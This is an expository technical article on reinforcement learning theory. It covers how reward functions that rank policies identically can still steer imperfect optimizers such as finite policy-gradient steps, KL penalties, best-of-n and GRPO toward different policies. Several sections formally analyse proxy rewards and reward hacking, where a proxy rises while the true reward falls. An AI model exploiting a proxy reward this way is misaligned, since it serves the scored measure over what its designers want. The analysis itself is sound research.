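# How Reward Functions Differ Under Imperfect Optimization

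## The question and the terms it needs

Reinforcement learning is a family of machine-learning methods where a system tries actions, receives numerical scores for them, and changes its behaviour to raise those scores. A reward function assigns the scores. Engineers use these methods to train robots and game-playing programs, and AI companies use them to turn raw language models into assistants. Many reward functions can describe the same task, so researchers need a way to tell when two are equivalent. The usual test compares the best possible behaviour under each, but training generally stops before reaching it. Two reward functions that share an optimum, or even rank all behaviours in the same order, may not lead to the same result when training stops short of that optimum.

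### Reward, policy and return

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training language models, starts from a thermostat that has to keep a room at 70°F. The state is the current temperature, and the action is to turn the heater on or off. The reward is 1 whenever the temperature lies within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state: "heater on below 70°F, off otherwise" is one policy, and tossing a coin at every step is another. The expected return of a policy π is the average total reward it earns,

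J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …],

where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. An optimal policy is one with the highest J. The obvious on-below-70 rule may not be optimal, since that depends on how fast the room heats and cools. As Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, point out, J also puts all the other policies in order.

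The same terms apply to language models. The state is a prompt, the action is a whole response, and the policy is the model, which gives every possible response some probability. The reward usually comes from a reward model, a second network that learns from people's choices between pairs of responses. The episode ends after one response, so there is nothing to discount. Suppose a prompt asks for a summary of an article, and the model writes an accurate summary half the time and a faulty one otherwise. If the reward model scores the accurate summary 2 and the faulty one −1, the expected return is 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. The optimal policy always writes the accurate summary, so its expected return is 2.

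The true reward is what a system's designers want, and the proxy reward is what they optimize in its place, such as a reward model's score. Lambert writes that even a nearly perfectly trained reward model at best correlates with how well the model trained against it serves users. Measuring the gap between the two rewards directly takes many human judgements, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. Its score, the gold reward, stands in for the true reward, and they trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on its judgements. Having both scores for every response makes it possible to detect overoptimization, where the proxy reward keeps rising while the true reward falls. A prior question is how two rewards can differ under imperfect optimization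 when they rank policies the same way.

### Why researchers compare optima

A policy gradient method adjusts a policy's parameters in the direction that raises expected return. The survey *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control* (2023) restates a theorem for finite environments and softmax policies (one adjustable number per action in each state, which a formula turns into probabilities): with a constant step size of at most (1 − γ)³/8, the policy's value converges to the optimal value in every state as the number of steps goes to infinity. This holds even though expected return is not a concave function of the parameters, and gradient methods can settle on poor local peaks of non-concave functions. If every run ends at an optimum, the optimal policies are most of what one needs to know about a reward. Skalse and colleagues note that someone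 who wants a reward only to compute an optimal policy can accept any reward that has the same optimal policies as the true one.

Comparing reward functions without an optimizer also has the practical advantage of requiring no training. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) describes the older method of training a policy on a learned reward and inspecting its behaviour. This method can reject a good reward because the training algorithm failed, or accept a bad one that happens to produce the right behaviour in the test environment. The paper instead proposes EPIC, a distance that compares the reward functions directly. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) also aims to compare rewards without learning policies, and states that the comparison should capture how far their optimal policies coincide. Researchers disagree about whether a comparison should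 leave out the optimizer.

### Where training stops short

The convergence theorem assumes exact gradients and unlimited time. Even with exact gradients, convergence can take impractically long. In *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, Li, Wei and colleagues (2021) constructed an environment with at most three actions per state and started the policy with all actions equally likely. With rewards between −1 and 1, reducing the average shortfall from the optimum to 0.07 takes a number of gradient steps on the order of |S| raised to the power 2^(c/(1−γ)), divided by the step size. Here |S| is the number of states, c is a constant, and 1/(1−γ) is roughly how many steps ahead still matter. The states form a chain, and the time to learn the right action at one state grows at least like the 1.5th power of the time needed two states earlier. Ignoring constants,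 if one state takes 1,000 steps, the state two places later takes at least about 32,000, and the state two places after that at least about 5.6 million.

This is a deliberately constructed worst case, and natural policy gradient, which is related to the algorithms in common use, avoids the problem. Still, the example shows that the theorem is not a guarantee about runs of realistic length.

*On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) describes a simpler obstacle. A policy that never reaches a rewarding state has a gradient of exactly zero, however bad the policy is. Reaching such a state occasionally doesn't help much. In a chain of length H where only the far end gives a reward, a policy that gives each correct action a probability below 1/4 has a gradient no larger than (1/3)^(H/4) once H is large enough. At H = 600, that bound is less than 10⁻⁷¹. The thermostat has a mild version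 of this problem, because in a room at 50°F, heating and not heating both earn 0 for a good while.

Recent training records are broadly consistent with this. In *CodeScout* (2026), which studies agents that search through code, the reward curves of the 4-billion and 14-billion-parameter models were still rising when training ended, while the curve of the 1.7-billion-parameter model had mostly flattened. *PRISM* (2026) reports that many mathematics and coding scores kept improving late into training. A flat curve does not prove that training has reached the maximum either. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons, interprets a plateau as the point where training has reinforced nearly all the success that the base policy, the model from which optimization starts, could already produce.

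### Five imperfect optimizers

An imperfect optimizer is any procedure that raises expected reward without reaching the maximum. Five such procedures are relevant here, and real training runs usually combine several.

**Finitely many policy-gradient steps.** The trainer moves the parameters a fixed number of small steps along the gradient, recomputing it each time. For a softmax policy and a single prompt, the push on a response equals its probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the current average. In the summary example, the accurate summary gets 0.5 × (2 − 0.5) = 0.75. If the model wrote it only 1% of the time, the average would be −0.97 and the push 0.01 × 2.97, or about 0.03, which is 25 times weaker, although the optimum is the same. Progress also slows near the optimum. *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (2021) gives a shortfall that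 shrinks in proportion to 1/t after t exact steps, so halving it takes roughly twice as many steps in total.

**Sampled gradients.** An exact gradient averages over every response the model could give, which is infeasible for text, so trainers estimate it from a batch of sampled responses. In the first stage of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which trained a reasoning model, each step used 32 questions with 16 responses each. Smaller batches give very noisy estimates. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) used two problems with eight attempts each and a right-or-wrong reward. After step 300, the share of correct answers in a batch ranged from 0 to 0.94, around a long-run mean of 0.33 to 0.50. Two runs on the same reward can therefore end with different policies, so a fair comparison of two rewards has to compare the spread of policies each tends to produce.

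**A KL penalty or KL budget.** Trainers often want the model to stay close to its base policy, and they measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a new policy p and a base policy q it is the sum, over all responses y, of p(y) ln(p(y)/q(y)), in units called nats. Take the base policy that writes the accurate summary half the time, and a trained policy that writes it 90% of the time:

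KL = 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368 nats.

A policy that writes it every time has a divergence of ln 2, or 0.693 nats, from the base policy. If the base policy had written it only 1% of the time, the divergence of a policy that always writes it would be ln 100, about 4.6 nats. Swapping p and q in the first calculation gives a different value, 0.511, so the divergence is not strictly a distance.

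A KL penalty subtracts β times this divergence from the expected reward, where the trainer chooses β. A KL budget caps the divergence at a fixed value. Either can keep even a perfect optimizer from reaching the maximum reward. With β = 1, the policy that is always accurate earns a return of 2 but nets 1.31 after the penalty, while the 90% policy earns 1.7 and nets 1.33. In practice, β can be tiny and the reference model can change during training. *DeepSeek-R1* used a β of 0.001 and replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps.

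**Early stopping** means deliberately ending a training run while the reward is still rising, for instance because a separate check of quality has stopped improving. Its effects can be hard to distinguish from those of a KL penalty. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the gold reward depended only on how far the policy had moved from its start, whatever the size of the penalty, so the penalty acted much like early stopping. They warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

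**Best-of-n** draws n responses from the model and keeps the one with the highest reward. The model's parameters don't change, but the kept response follows a new distribution, so best-of-n defines a policy. In the summary example, it returns the accurate summary with probability 3/4 for n = 2 and 15/16 for n = 4. Gao and colleagues calculate its divergence from the base policy as ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 6 nats for n = 1,000 and only 10 for n = 60,000. The formula assumes that ties are rare. With just two possible responses and n = 2, it gives 0.19 nats, while the actual divergence is 0.13. The selection depends only on the order of the scores, so widening the gaps between them has no effect.

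### Turner's question

In his doctoral dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Alex Turner observed that two reward functions with the same set of optimal policies need not produce the same distribution over learned policies. His Question F.36 is about when two reward functions that induce the same ordering over policies "tend to incentivize similar learned policies". This condition is stricter than the usual test of whether two rewards have the same optimal policies. Rewards with the same policy ordering always share their optimal policies, but rewards that share their optimal policies can still order policies differently, as *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes.

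Turner illustrated the puzzle with two changes to the reward that both preserve the ordering of policies. The first is a positive affine change, which multiplies the reward by a positive number and adds a constant. For a fixed learning process and a fixed distribution over the network's starting parameters, this change sometimes leaves the distribution of resulting policies as it was, provided that no numerical overflow or instability intervenes. The second is potential shaping, which often changes that distribution. Shaping picks a function Φ of the state and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each move from state s to state s′. If Φ is minus the distance from 70°F and γ is close to 1, the thermostat now earns about one extra point for warming the room from 60°F to 61°F, a move that used to earn nothing. According to Turner, such shaping often speeds up learning and alters which policies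 a run tends to reach after a fixed number of steps. He asked, "What is the fundamental difference?" but did not offer an answer.

His remark that shaping improves learning needs qualification. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) calls the guarantee behind shaping "a fixed-point statement, not a convergence-rate statement", and a badly chosen Φ can slow learning arbitrarily. The review *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates the proofs that shaping is safe from the much patchier evidence that it helps. *When a Correct Reward Is Not Enough* (2026) tested shaping in a simulated trading game, with a Φ computed from the game's known mathematical solution. It trained five policies on the original reward and five on the shaped one, in pairs with the same starting weights and market data. Shaping raised the spread of the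 per-step rewards by about 75%, so it did change the learning signal. Mean payoff was 1.57 higher with shaping, with a 95% interval from −5.00 to 8.14, and payoff improved in three of the five pairs. Five pairs are too few to rule out either a benefit or a harm.

Turner's question is about how rewards rank policies, including randomized ones. With language models, people often mean something weaker by identical rankings, namely that two reward models put the responses to each prompt in the same order. Two rewards can rank responses identically but rank policies differently. Suppose one reward model scores three summaries 10, 6 and 0, and another scores them 10, 2 and 0. Both put the summaries in the same order. But a policy that always writes the middle summary earns 6 under the first reward and 2 under the second, while a policy that chooses between the best and the worst with equal probability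 earns an average of 5 under both, so the two rewards rank these policies in opposite orders. Best-of-n selects the same summary under either reward, but the policy gradients can differ. Whether rewards that rank identically lead to the same behaviour therefore depends on whether the ranking is of policies or of responses.

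## What it takes for two rewards to rank policies the same

The traditional test for two rewards checks whether they have the same optimal policies and ignores how they rank all other policies. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, illustrate this with a small grid that contains a goal and a fire. If the task is only to reach the goal as fast as possible, walking straight into the fire and standing still at the start both count only as non-optimal, although walking into the fire is plainly worse. Because training usually stops short of the optimum, Skalse and colleagues suggest that it may be prudent to preserve the whole policy ranking.

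### Three changes that keep the ranking

Two rewards rank policies the same if and only if some combination of three changes turns one into the other: multiplying the reward by a positive number, potential shaping, and redistributing reward over next states without changing its expected value. This holds in environments with finitely many states and actions, where the agent can reach every state. Skalse and Abate (2024) state the theorem in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, and *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* contains a full proof.

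The simplest way to change a reward without changing how it ranks policies is to multiply it by a positive constant. If a thermostat earns 10 instead of 1 for each step near 70°F, every policy's return grows tenfold, so the ranking stays the same. Multiplying by −1 would reverse the ranking.

For shaping, suppose an agent can go straight to its destination for a reward of 2, or stop on the way and receive 0 for the first leg and 3 for the second. With a discount factor of 0.9, the detour returns 0 + 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, more than the direct route. Shaping with a Φ of 10 at the stop and 0 elsewhere adds 0.9 × 10 = 9 to the first leg's reward and subtracts 10 from the second's, making the rewards 9 and −7. The detour still returns 9 − 0.9 × 7 = 2.7. The same cancellation happens on every path, because each state's Φ is added once and subtracted a step later, except for the starting state's Φ, which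 is only subtracted. Shaping therefore changes every policy's return by the same amount, the negative of the average Φ over the starting states.

If episodes never end, adding a constant c to the reward at every step is a special case of shaping, with Φ equal to −c/(1 − γ) everywhere. If a policy can end an episode early, a positive c favours policies that prolong the episode, which can change the ranking.

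Redistribution matters only when an action's outcome is random. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification* gives the example of a slippery grid where the action "right" moves the agent straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, each with probability 1/3. The other actions slip in the same way. Suppose one reward gives 1 for any of these rightward moves, and another gives −1 for the straight move and 2 for each diagonal. Both average 1. If leftward moves give the same amounts with the opposite sign, the two rewards have equal averages for all four actions, so every policy has the same return under both. Redistribution can also change the reward for an impossible move in any way, since no policy ever receives it.

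The equivalence holds for one environment and one discount factor. On a grid that isn't slippery, the action "right" earns 1 under one of these rewards and −1 under the other, so the best direction is now different for each. The equivalence also fails for the shaped detour when the discount factor drops to 0.5. The direct route then scores higher under the original reward, by 2 to 1.5, while the detour scores 9 − 0.5 × 7 = 5.5 under the shaped reward. Changing the starting states makes no difference as long as the agent can still reach every state.

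When a language model answers each prompt with a single response, the state is the prompt, and shaping adds the same constant to the scores of all responses to that prompt. By the theorem, two reward models then rank policies the same when one's scores are a positive multiple of the other's plus a constant. The constant can differ between prompts, but the multiple must be the same for all of them.

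### Why the returns must lie on a line

The proof separates what a policy does from what a reward pays for it. The occupancy measure of a policy π lists, for every state s, action a and next state s′, how often the policy makes that move, with later moves discounted:

η(s, a, s′) = the sum over t = 0, 1, 2, … of γᵗ × P(the move at step t is from s to s′ by action a).

Each such move earns R(s, a, s′), so the expected return is the sum, over all moves, of η(s, a, s′) × R(s, a, s′). In the detour example, a policy that makes the stop with probability p has an occupancy of 1 − p on the direct route, p on the first leg and 0.9p on the second. Its return is 2(1 − p) + 0 × p + 3 × 0.9p, or 2 + 0.7p. The return is linear in the occupancies, which the policy determines, and also linear in the reward.

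A policy's return is linear in its occupancy measure but generally not in its action probabilities. For example, a policy in a hallway might toss a coin once, then always go left or always go right. Its occupancy measure is the average of those of "always left" and "always right", so its return is the average of their returns. A policy that tosses a coin at every step averages their action probabilities instead. It mostly wanders near the middle, so its return can be quite different.

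Mixing policies with a single coin toss is enough to show how the returns of two rewards with the same ranking must be related. Suppose that J₁ is not the same for all policies. Let π⁺ be a policy with the highest J₁ and π⁻ one with the lowest. The return of any other policy π lies somewhere in between, so for some λ between 0 and 1

J₁(π) = λJ₁(π⁺) + (1 − λ)J₁(π⁻).

The right-hand side is also the return of a mixed policy that follows π⁺ with probability λ and π⁻ otherwise. The first reward therefore ranks π and the mixed policy equal. If the second reward has the same policy ranking, it must rank them equal too, and hence

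J₂(π) = λJ₂(π⁺) + (1 − λ)J₂(π⁻).

Solving the first equation for λ and substituting the result into the second gives

J₂(π) = a·J₁(π) + c, with a = [J₂(π⁺) − J₂(π⁻)] / [J₁(π⁺) − J₁(π⁻)].

Both rewards put π⁺ strictly above π⁻, so a is positive. Conversely, any two returns related in this way order all policies identically. The mixed policy can always be replaced by a memoryless policy with the same occupancy measure. This is needed because the mixed policy depends on its coin toss, while a policy here depends only on the current state. In each state, the memoryless policy takes each action with probability equal to that action's share of the averaged measure in that state.

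Finally, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification* counts dimensions to show that no fourth kind of change to a reward could produce the same relation. With three states and two actions, a reward is a list of 3 × 2 × 3 = 18 numbers. The occupancy measures span only 4 dimensions, so there are 14 independent ways to change the reward without affecting the return of any policy. Redistribution accounts for 12 of them, and shaping accounts for the other 2 if Φ averages zero over the starting states. Scaling supplies the factor a, and shaping supplies the constant c when the average of Φ is not zero.

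The relation also explains why the plain distance between two lists of rewards is a poor measure of how much they differ. As Skalse and Abate note, a reward and a large multiple of it are far apart but rank all policies identically. A reward multiplied by 0.001 and the same reward multiplied by −0.001 are very close but rank policies in opposite orders. Distances designed to compare rewards, such as STARC, avoid this problem, since a STARC distance is zero exactly when the policy rankings agree.

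### Ranking responses is weaker

Two rewards can rank responses the same way but rank policies differently, as the earlier example of three summaries showed. For example, one reward model might score responses A, B and C as 1, 0.8 and 0, and another might score them as 1, 0.2 and 0. If an optimizer moves from always answering B to an even mixture of A and C, the expected reward falls from 0.8 to 0.5 under the first model but rises from 0.2 to 0.5 under the second, even though always answering A is optimal under both.

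A and C have the same scores under both rewards, so J₂ = a·J₁ + c can hold only if a = 1 and c = 0. B would then need the same score under both rewards too, but its score differs. Once the order of three responses is fixed, the policy ranking depends only on where the middle response's score lies between the worst and the best. With a score of 0.8, B is worth as much as an 80% chance of A and a 20% chance of C. Skalse and colleagues connect this to von Neumann and Morgenstern's result that preferences between lotteries determine a utility function up to a positive scale factor and an added constant. A randomized policy is a lottery over responses, so ranking all policies requires ranking lotteries, which takes more information than the order of the responses.

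With more than one prompt, two rewards can order the responses to each prompt the same way but rank policies differently, even if the policies aren't randomized. Suppose two prompts are equally common. A good answer scores 1 on the first and 0.6 on the second, and a bad answer to either scores 0. A policy that gets only the first prompt right averages 0.5, and a policy that gets only the second right averages 0.3. Doubling all scores on the second prompt keeps the order of the responses to each prompt, but it raises the second policy's average to 0.6, above the first policy's 0.5.

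The difference also matters for what a reward model can learn from human comparisons. Perfectly consistent comparisons would reveal only the order of the responses, however many one collected, and Skalse and colleagues note that the order isn't enough in environments where chance plays a part. Noisy comparisons can reveal more. Under a common model of human choice, the probability of preferring A to B is 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is A's reward minus B's. If A's true reward is 1, people would choose A about 55% of the time when B's is 0.8 and about 69% of the time when it is 0.2. With enough data, one could tell the two rewards apart by how often people disagree. Skalse and colleagues stress that this inference depends heavily on the assumed formula for the noise, which real raters may not follow.

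### Exact maximization over a fixed set

Two rewards with the same policy ranking give the same result under an important class of imperfect optimizers, those that find the exact maximum over a fixed set of policies Π. This holds however few policies Π contains and however far they are from optimal. Suppose π has the highest J₁ in Π, so J₁(π) ≥ J₁(π′) for every π′ in Π. Since the rankings agree, J₂(π) ≥ J₂(π′) for every π′ in Π too, so π also has the highest J₂. The same argument works with the rewards swapped. If several policies tie for the maximum, the optimizer must also break the tie by a rule that doesn't depend on the reward's values.

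A KL budget is a limit of this kind. The set of policies within a given divergence of the base policy depends on the base policy and the budget, not on the reward. In the earlier summary example, where the base policy writes an accurate summary half the time, a budget of 0.368 nats allows the accurate share to rise to 90%. A perfect optimizer reaches 90% whether the accurate and faulty summaries score 2 and −1 or 20 and −10. A small network's limited capacity would work the same way if the optimizer could find the best policy the network can represent.

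Two rewards can rank responses the same way and still lead exact maximization to different policies. Suppose Π contains only "always B" and a policy that gives A half the time and C the other half. If A, B and C score 1, 0.8 and 0, exact maximization picks "always B", which averages 0.8 while the mixture averages 0.5. If B scores 0.2 instead, the ranking of responses is unchanged, but exact maximization picks the mixture.

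The argument fails if the reward affects which policies are available. For example, the reward determines the gradients, so it affects which policies a gradient method can reach in 1,000 steps. The argument also doesn't cover optimizers with a KL penalty. They maximize expected reward minus the penalty, and two rewards that rank policies the same by expected reward may rank them differently once the penalty is subtracted. The reward's scale also matters if the optimizer stops within even a small fixed tolerance of the best return. With a tolerance of 0.1, it may accept many policies under a reward that ranges from 0 to 1. If the reward is multiplied by 10, the same tolerance accepts only policies within 0.01 of the best on the original scale.

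Abel and colleagues distinguish two roles of reward. It defines the task, and it provides the "bread crumbs" that help an agent learn the task efficiently. Two rewards that rank policies the same way define the same task, but they can still differ in how they guide an agent's learning.

### A guarantee for every search path

Along any of those routes, if J₂ = a·J₁ + c, a training step that raises J₁ by 0.1 still raises J₂ by 0.1a, so improving one reward never lowers the other, wherever the run stops. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) investigates whether any looser relation between a proxy reward and the true reward gives the same guarantee.

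They model optimization as a search that produces a sequence of candidate policies and tends to move towards higher proxy reward. They make no assumption about the path, on the grounds that researchers understand the training of modern systems poorly and that its results are often random and suboptimal. Two rewards are hackable on a set of policies if the set contains some π and π′ with

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

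Two rewards are unhackable if they never rank a pair of policies, π and π′, in opposite orders. A single such pair is enough to defeat a guarantee, because the search may go directly from π to π′. The rankings can therefore differ only where one reward ties two policies and the other does not. A constant reward ties all policies, so it is unhackable with respect to every other reward but useless as a proxy.

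Ties give no useful freedom when all policies are available. Suppose the rewards are again (1, 0.8, 0) and (1, 0.2, 0), and a policy gives each response a probability of 1/3. Moving 0.02 of probability away from B, half to A and half to C, changes the first expected reward by 0.01 − 0.02 × 0.8 = −0.006 and the second by 0.01 − 0.02 × 0.2 = +0.006. The same shift has the same effect from any policy that gives B a probability of at least 0.02, and a smaller shift makes both changes smaller but keeps their signs.

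The general proof follows the same idea. Around a given policy, the occupancy measures with the same J₁ form a flat surface, and so do those with the same J₂. If the two surfaces cross at an angle, there is a wedge between them where one return is higher and the other lower than at the given policy. If the set of policies includes everything close enough to the given policy, some of them lie in that wedge. The rewards can avoid a conflict only if the surfaces coincide, which means they rank policies either identically or in exactly the opposite order. Opposite rankings also conflict, so Skalse and colleagues conclude that on any such set, two rewards with non-constant returns are unhackable only if they have the same policy ranking.

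Two rewards can rank policies differently even when we consider only good policies. Suppose one policy answers A 96% of the time and B 4% of the time, and another answers A 98% of the time and C 2% of the time. Under the reward (1, 0.8, 0), they earn 0.992 and 0.98. Under (1, 0.2, 0), they earn 0.968 and 0.98, so their order reverses. Both policies are nearly deterministic and within 0.04 of the optimum under either reward. The theorem applies to policies within any fixed margin of the optimum and to policies that nearly always take the same action in each state.

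### Exceptions for finite sets

When the set of policies is finite, a reward can change somewhat without changing the ranking. Suppose the only policies are "always A", "always B" and "always C", with rewards (1, 0.8, 0). If B's reward gradually rises, the order stays the same until it reaches 1, where A and B tie. The reward (1, 1, 0) doesn't reverse the order of any pair, but its ranking is different because of the tie. With infinitely many policies, even the slightest increase would change the ranking, because some pairs are so close in value that it would reverse them.

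Skalse and colleagues use this idea to prove that, for a finite set of policies, every reward has an unhackable partner with a different ranking and a non-constant return. Their theorem assumes only that two policies in the set have different occupancy measures, which is slightly too weak. If the set has just two policies and neither reward gives them equal returns, the two rankings are either identical or opposite, and opposite rankings make the pair hackable. The argument holds if the set contains three policies whose occupancy measures don't lie on one line.

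Small differences in the numbers can determine whether a simplified reward is safe. In one of the paper's examples, a robot chooses which of three rooms to clean: the attic, the bedroom and the kitchen. If each room is truly worth 1, a proxy that leaves out the kitchen is unhackable, but one that counts only the attic is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning both other rooms. If the rooms are truly worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that gives them equal value is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the same proxy is hackable because it ranks the attic and bedroom together, truly worth 2.5, above the kitchen alone.

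These exceptions disappear once the robot can randomize. For example, the proxy that leaves out the kitchen gives 1 to cleaning only the attic and 0.9 to a gamble that cleans all three rooms with probability 0.45 and none otherwise. The gamble is actually better, since the true values are 1 and 1.35. Language models normally sample their responses, so their policies belong to the continuous case. Some infinite sets still allow exceptions if they leave out enough of the possible mixtures. The rewards (1, 0.8, 0) and (1, 0, 0) for A, B and C never conflict on the set that contains "always A" and all mixtures of B and C. Adding the mixtures of A and C creates a conflict, because a policy with a 10% chance of A and a 90% chance of C beats "always B" by 0.1 to 0 under the second reward but loses to it by 0.1 to 0.8 under the first.

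Skalse and colleagues conclude that preventing reward hacking requires limiting either the available policies or the optimization itself. They also concede that their definition is arguably too strict, because it treats all pairs of policies on which the rewards conflict alike, including pairs that would never come up in training. An agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to come across a policy that solves climate change, so it hardly matters that a dishwashing reward undervalues that policy. A hackable proxy may therefore be harmless in practice, and they leave the question of when such a proxy is safe under limited optimization to later work.

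## What scaling, constants and shaping change during training

When two rewards rank all policies the same way, their returns satisfy J₂ = a·J₁ + c with a positive a. A policy-gradient method changes the policy's parameters θ in steps,

θ ← θ + η∇J(θ),

where ∇J is the gradient of the expected return and η is the learning rate. The relation between the returns holds for every policy, so it holds for every θ, and differentiating both sides gives

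∇J₂(θ) = a·∇J₁(θ).

The constant *c* drops out of the gradient, and *a* changes the gradient's length but not its direction. Training on the second reward with learning rate η/*a* therefore exactly reproduces each step of training on the first with learning rate η. If both runs use the same small learning rate, they follow the same path through policy space, but the second moves *a* times as fast.

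In the summary example, the model starts by writing the accurate summary half the time, and the scores are 2 and −1. With exact gradients and a learning rate of 0.01, it needs about 220 steps to reach 90%. With scores of 20 and −10 it needs 22, and by then the run on the original scores has only reached 58%. The two runs follow the same path only if their steps are small, because a gradient describes the slope at one point. A run on a much larger reward can jump over a peak that the other run climbs.

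Potential shaping and redistribution leave a at 1, so they don't change the exact gradient. Turner observed that shaping alters which policies a run tends to reach, so this effect must come from something other than exact gradients. Real learners work with estimates, and their settings often depend on the size of individual rewards.

The argument requires both rewards to rank policies the same way, and ranking individual responses the same way is not enough. The rewards (1, 0.8, 0) and (1, 0.2, 0) rank responses A, B and C in the same order. If a model gives the three responses equal probability, B scores above the average of 0.6 under the first reward and below the average of 0.4 under the second. The gradient on B's logit is therefore +0.067 under the first reward and −0.067 under the second, so the two training runs differ from the first step.

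### When the size of the reward matters

Under plain gradient ascent, then, multiplying the reward is the same as multiplying the learning rate. Most neural networks train with other optimizers, and the usual choice, Adam, largely cancels the factor. Adam keeps a running average m of each parameter's gradient and a running average v of its square, and moves the parameter by

η·m/(√v + ε),

where ε is a tiny number, often 10⁻⁸, that prevents division by zero. Multiplying all rewards by 10 multiplies m by 10 and v by 100, so the ratio barely changes. The exception is a parameter whose gradients are no larger than ε. A steady gradient of 10⁻⁹ moves the parameter by 0.09η, and a gradient ten times as large moves it by 0.5η.

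Adam cancels the factor only if it applies to everything the optimizer is maximizing. Many training objectives include a bonus for randomness or a KL penalty, and a larger reward makes these terms relatively weaker (a later section covers the KL penalty). Some methods also train a critic, a network that predicts returns, by minimizing its squared error. Multiplying the rewards by 10 multiplies that error by 100. If the critic shares parameters with the policy, predicting returns then accounts for more of each update.

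Fixed thresholds make the scale matter again. Suppose a trainer clips rewards to between −1 and 1. Scores of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 pass through unchanged, but multiplied by 10 they all become 1, so the model can't learn to prefer one over another. Adding 1 to each score has the same effect. Capping the length of the gradient has a milder effect. With a cap of 1, gradients of length 0.3 and 3 become 0.3 and 1, so a tenfold difference in reward produces about a threefold difference in step size. If a trainer stops once the average reward rises by less than 0.01 per hundred steps, scaling up the reward makes the run last longer.

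### Dividing by each prompt's own spread

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the method behind DeepSeek-R1, removes the scale of the reward separately for each prompt. The model answers a prompt G times, and each answer with reward Rᵢ gets the weight

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − μ)/σ,

where μ is the mean and σ the standard deviation of the G rewards. The trainer then raises the probability of answers with positive weights and lowers that of the others. If two of eight attempts at a problem are right and each right answer earns 1, then μ is 0.25 and σ is 0.433. Right answers get a weight of 1.73 and wrong ones −0.58. Paying 10 per right answer, or adding 5 to every score, gives the same weights.

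This is harmless for a single prompt, but with several prompts GRPO also cancels differences that affect the policy ranking. Rescaling the scores preserves the ranking only if every prompt's scores are multiplied by the same factor. In the earlier example with two equally common prompts, doubling the scores on the second prompt reversed the order of two policies. GRPO computes the same weights before and after the doubling, so it can't be maximizing the expected reward in both cases.

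Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, worked out what it maximizes instead when answers are simply right or wrong. Let p be the probability that the model answers a prompt correctly. The standard deviation of the reward is √(p(1 − p)), so in large groups the average update is

∇p/√(p(1 − p)) = ∇(2 arcsin √p).

GRPO therefore performs gradient ascent on the average of 2 arcsin √p over the prompts, while the plain policy gradient uses the average of p. Both functions increase with p, so they rank policies the same way on any single prompt, and both averages are highest when the model solves everything. Across several prompts, however, they can rank imperfect policies differently. For example, a policy that solves each of two prompts 80% of the time has an average success rate of 0.80, while one that always solves the first and solves the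 second 58% of the time averages 0.79. The arcsine objective ranks the second policy higher, at 2.44 compared with 2.21 for the first.

The division weights each small gain in p by 1/√(p(1 − p)), which is 2 for a prompt the model solves half the time and about 4.6 for one it solves 5% or 95% of the time. In *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, Bay and Yearick (2026) calculated the effect on 215,608 mathematics problems, using success rates from 64 attempts at each by a Llama model. Problems with success rates below 10% or above 90% contribute 13.9% of the total gradient without the division and 24.7% with it.

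Those figures assume very large groups. In a group of eight, a problem that the model solves 5% of the time gets eight wrong answers about two-thirds of the time. All the weights are then zero, so the prompt contributes nothing. In a simulated run with groups of eight, Bay and Yearick found a smaller shift, from 14.3% to 17.0%. After 150 steps, the hardest quarter of the prompts had reached an average success rate of 0.99 with the division and 0.88 without it. Unlike in a language model, learning one prompt could not affect another, because each had its own single parameter. The standard deviation of right-or-wrong rewards is never more than 0.5, so dividing by it at least doubles every update, and part of the gap may just reflect faster learning.

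In real language models the benefit is less clear. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (Ge, Liang and colleagues, 2026) interprets the division as a separate step size for each prompt. It proves, for a simplified policy with one correct answer per question, that the objective curves less where the reward varies less, so longer steps are safe there. In its experiments on mathematics problems, dividing by each prompt's own spread beat both no division and division by a common spread at 1.5 billion parameters, but the three were statistically indistinguishable at 7 billion. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) reports 80-step runs of a 1-billion-parameter model on school mathematics. A variant without the division, which also drops a correction for answer length, scored 0.529 and 0.544 in two runs, against 0.526 for standard GRPO. The gap between the methods is about as large as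 the difference between two runs of the same method.

Very small groups discard even more of the reward. With two answers per prompt, the better one always gets a weight of 1 and the worse one −1, so only the sign of their reward difference affects the weights, as *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out. The rewards (1, 0.8, 0) and (1, 0.2, 0) therefore lead to identical training, although their exact gradients push B in opposite directions. With three answers, one of each kind, B's weight is 0.46 under the first reward and −0.46 under the second.

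### Shaping as a different first guess

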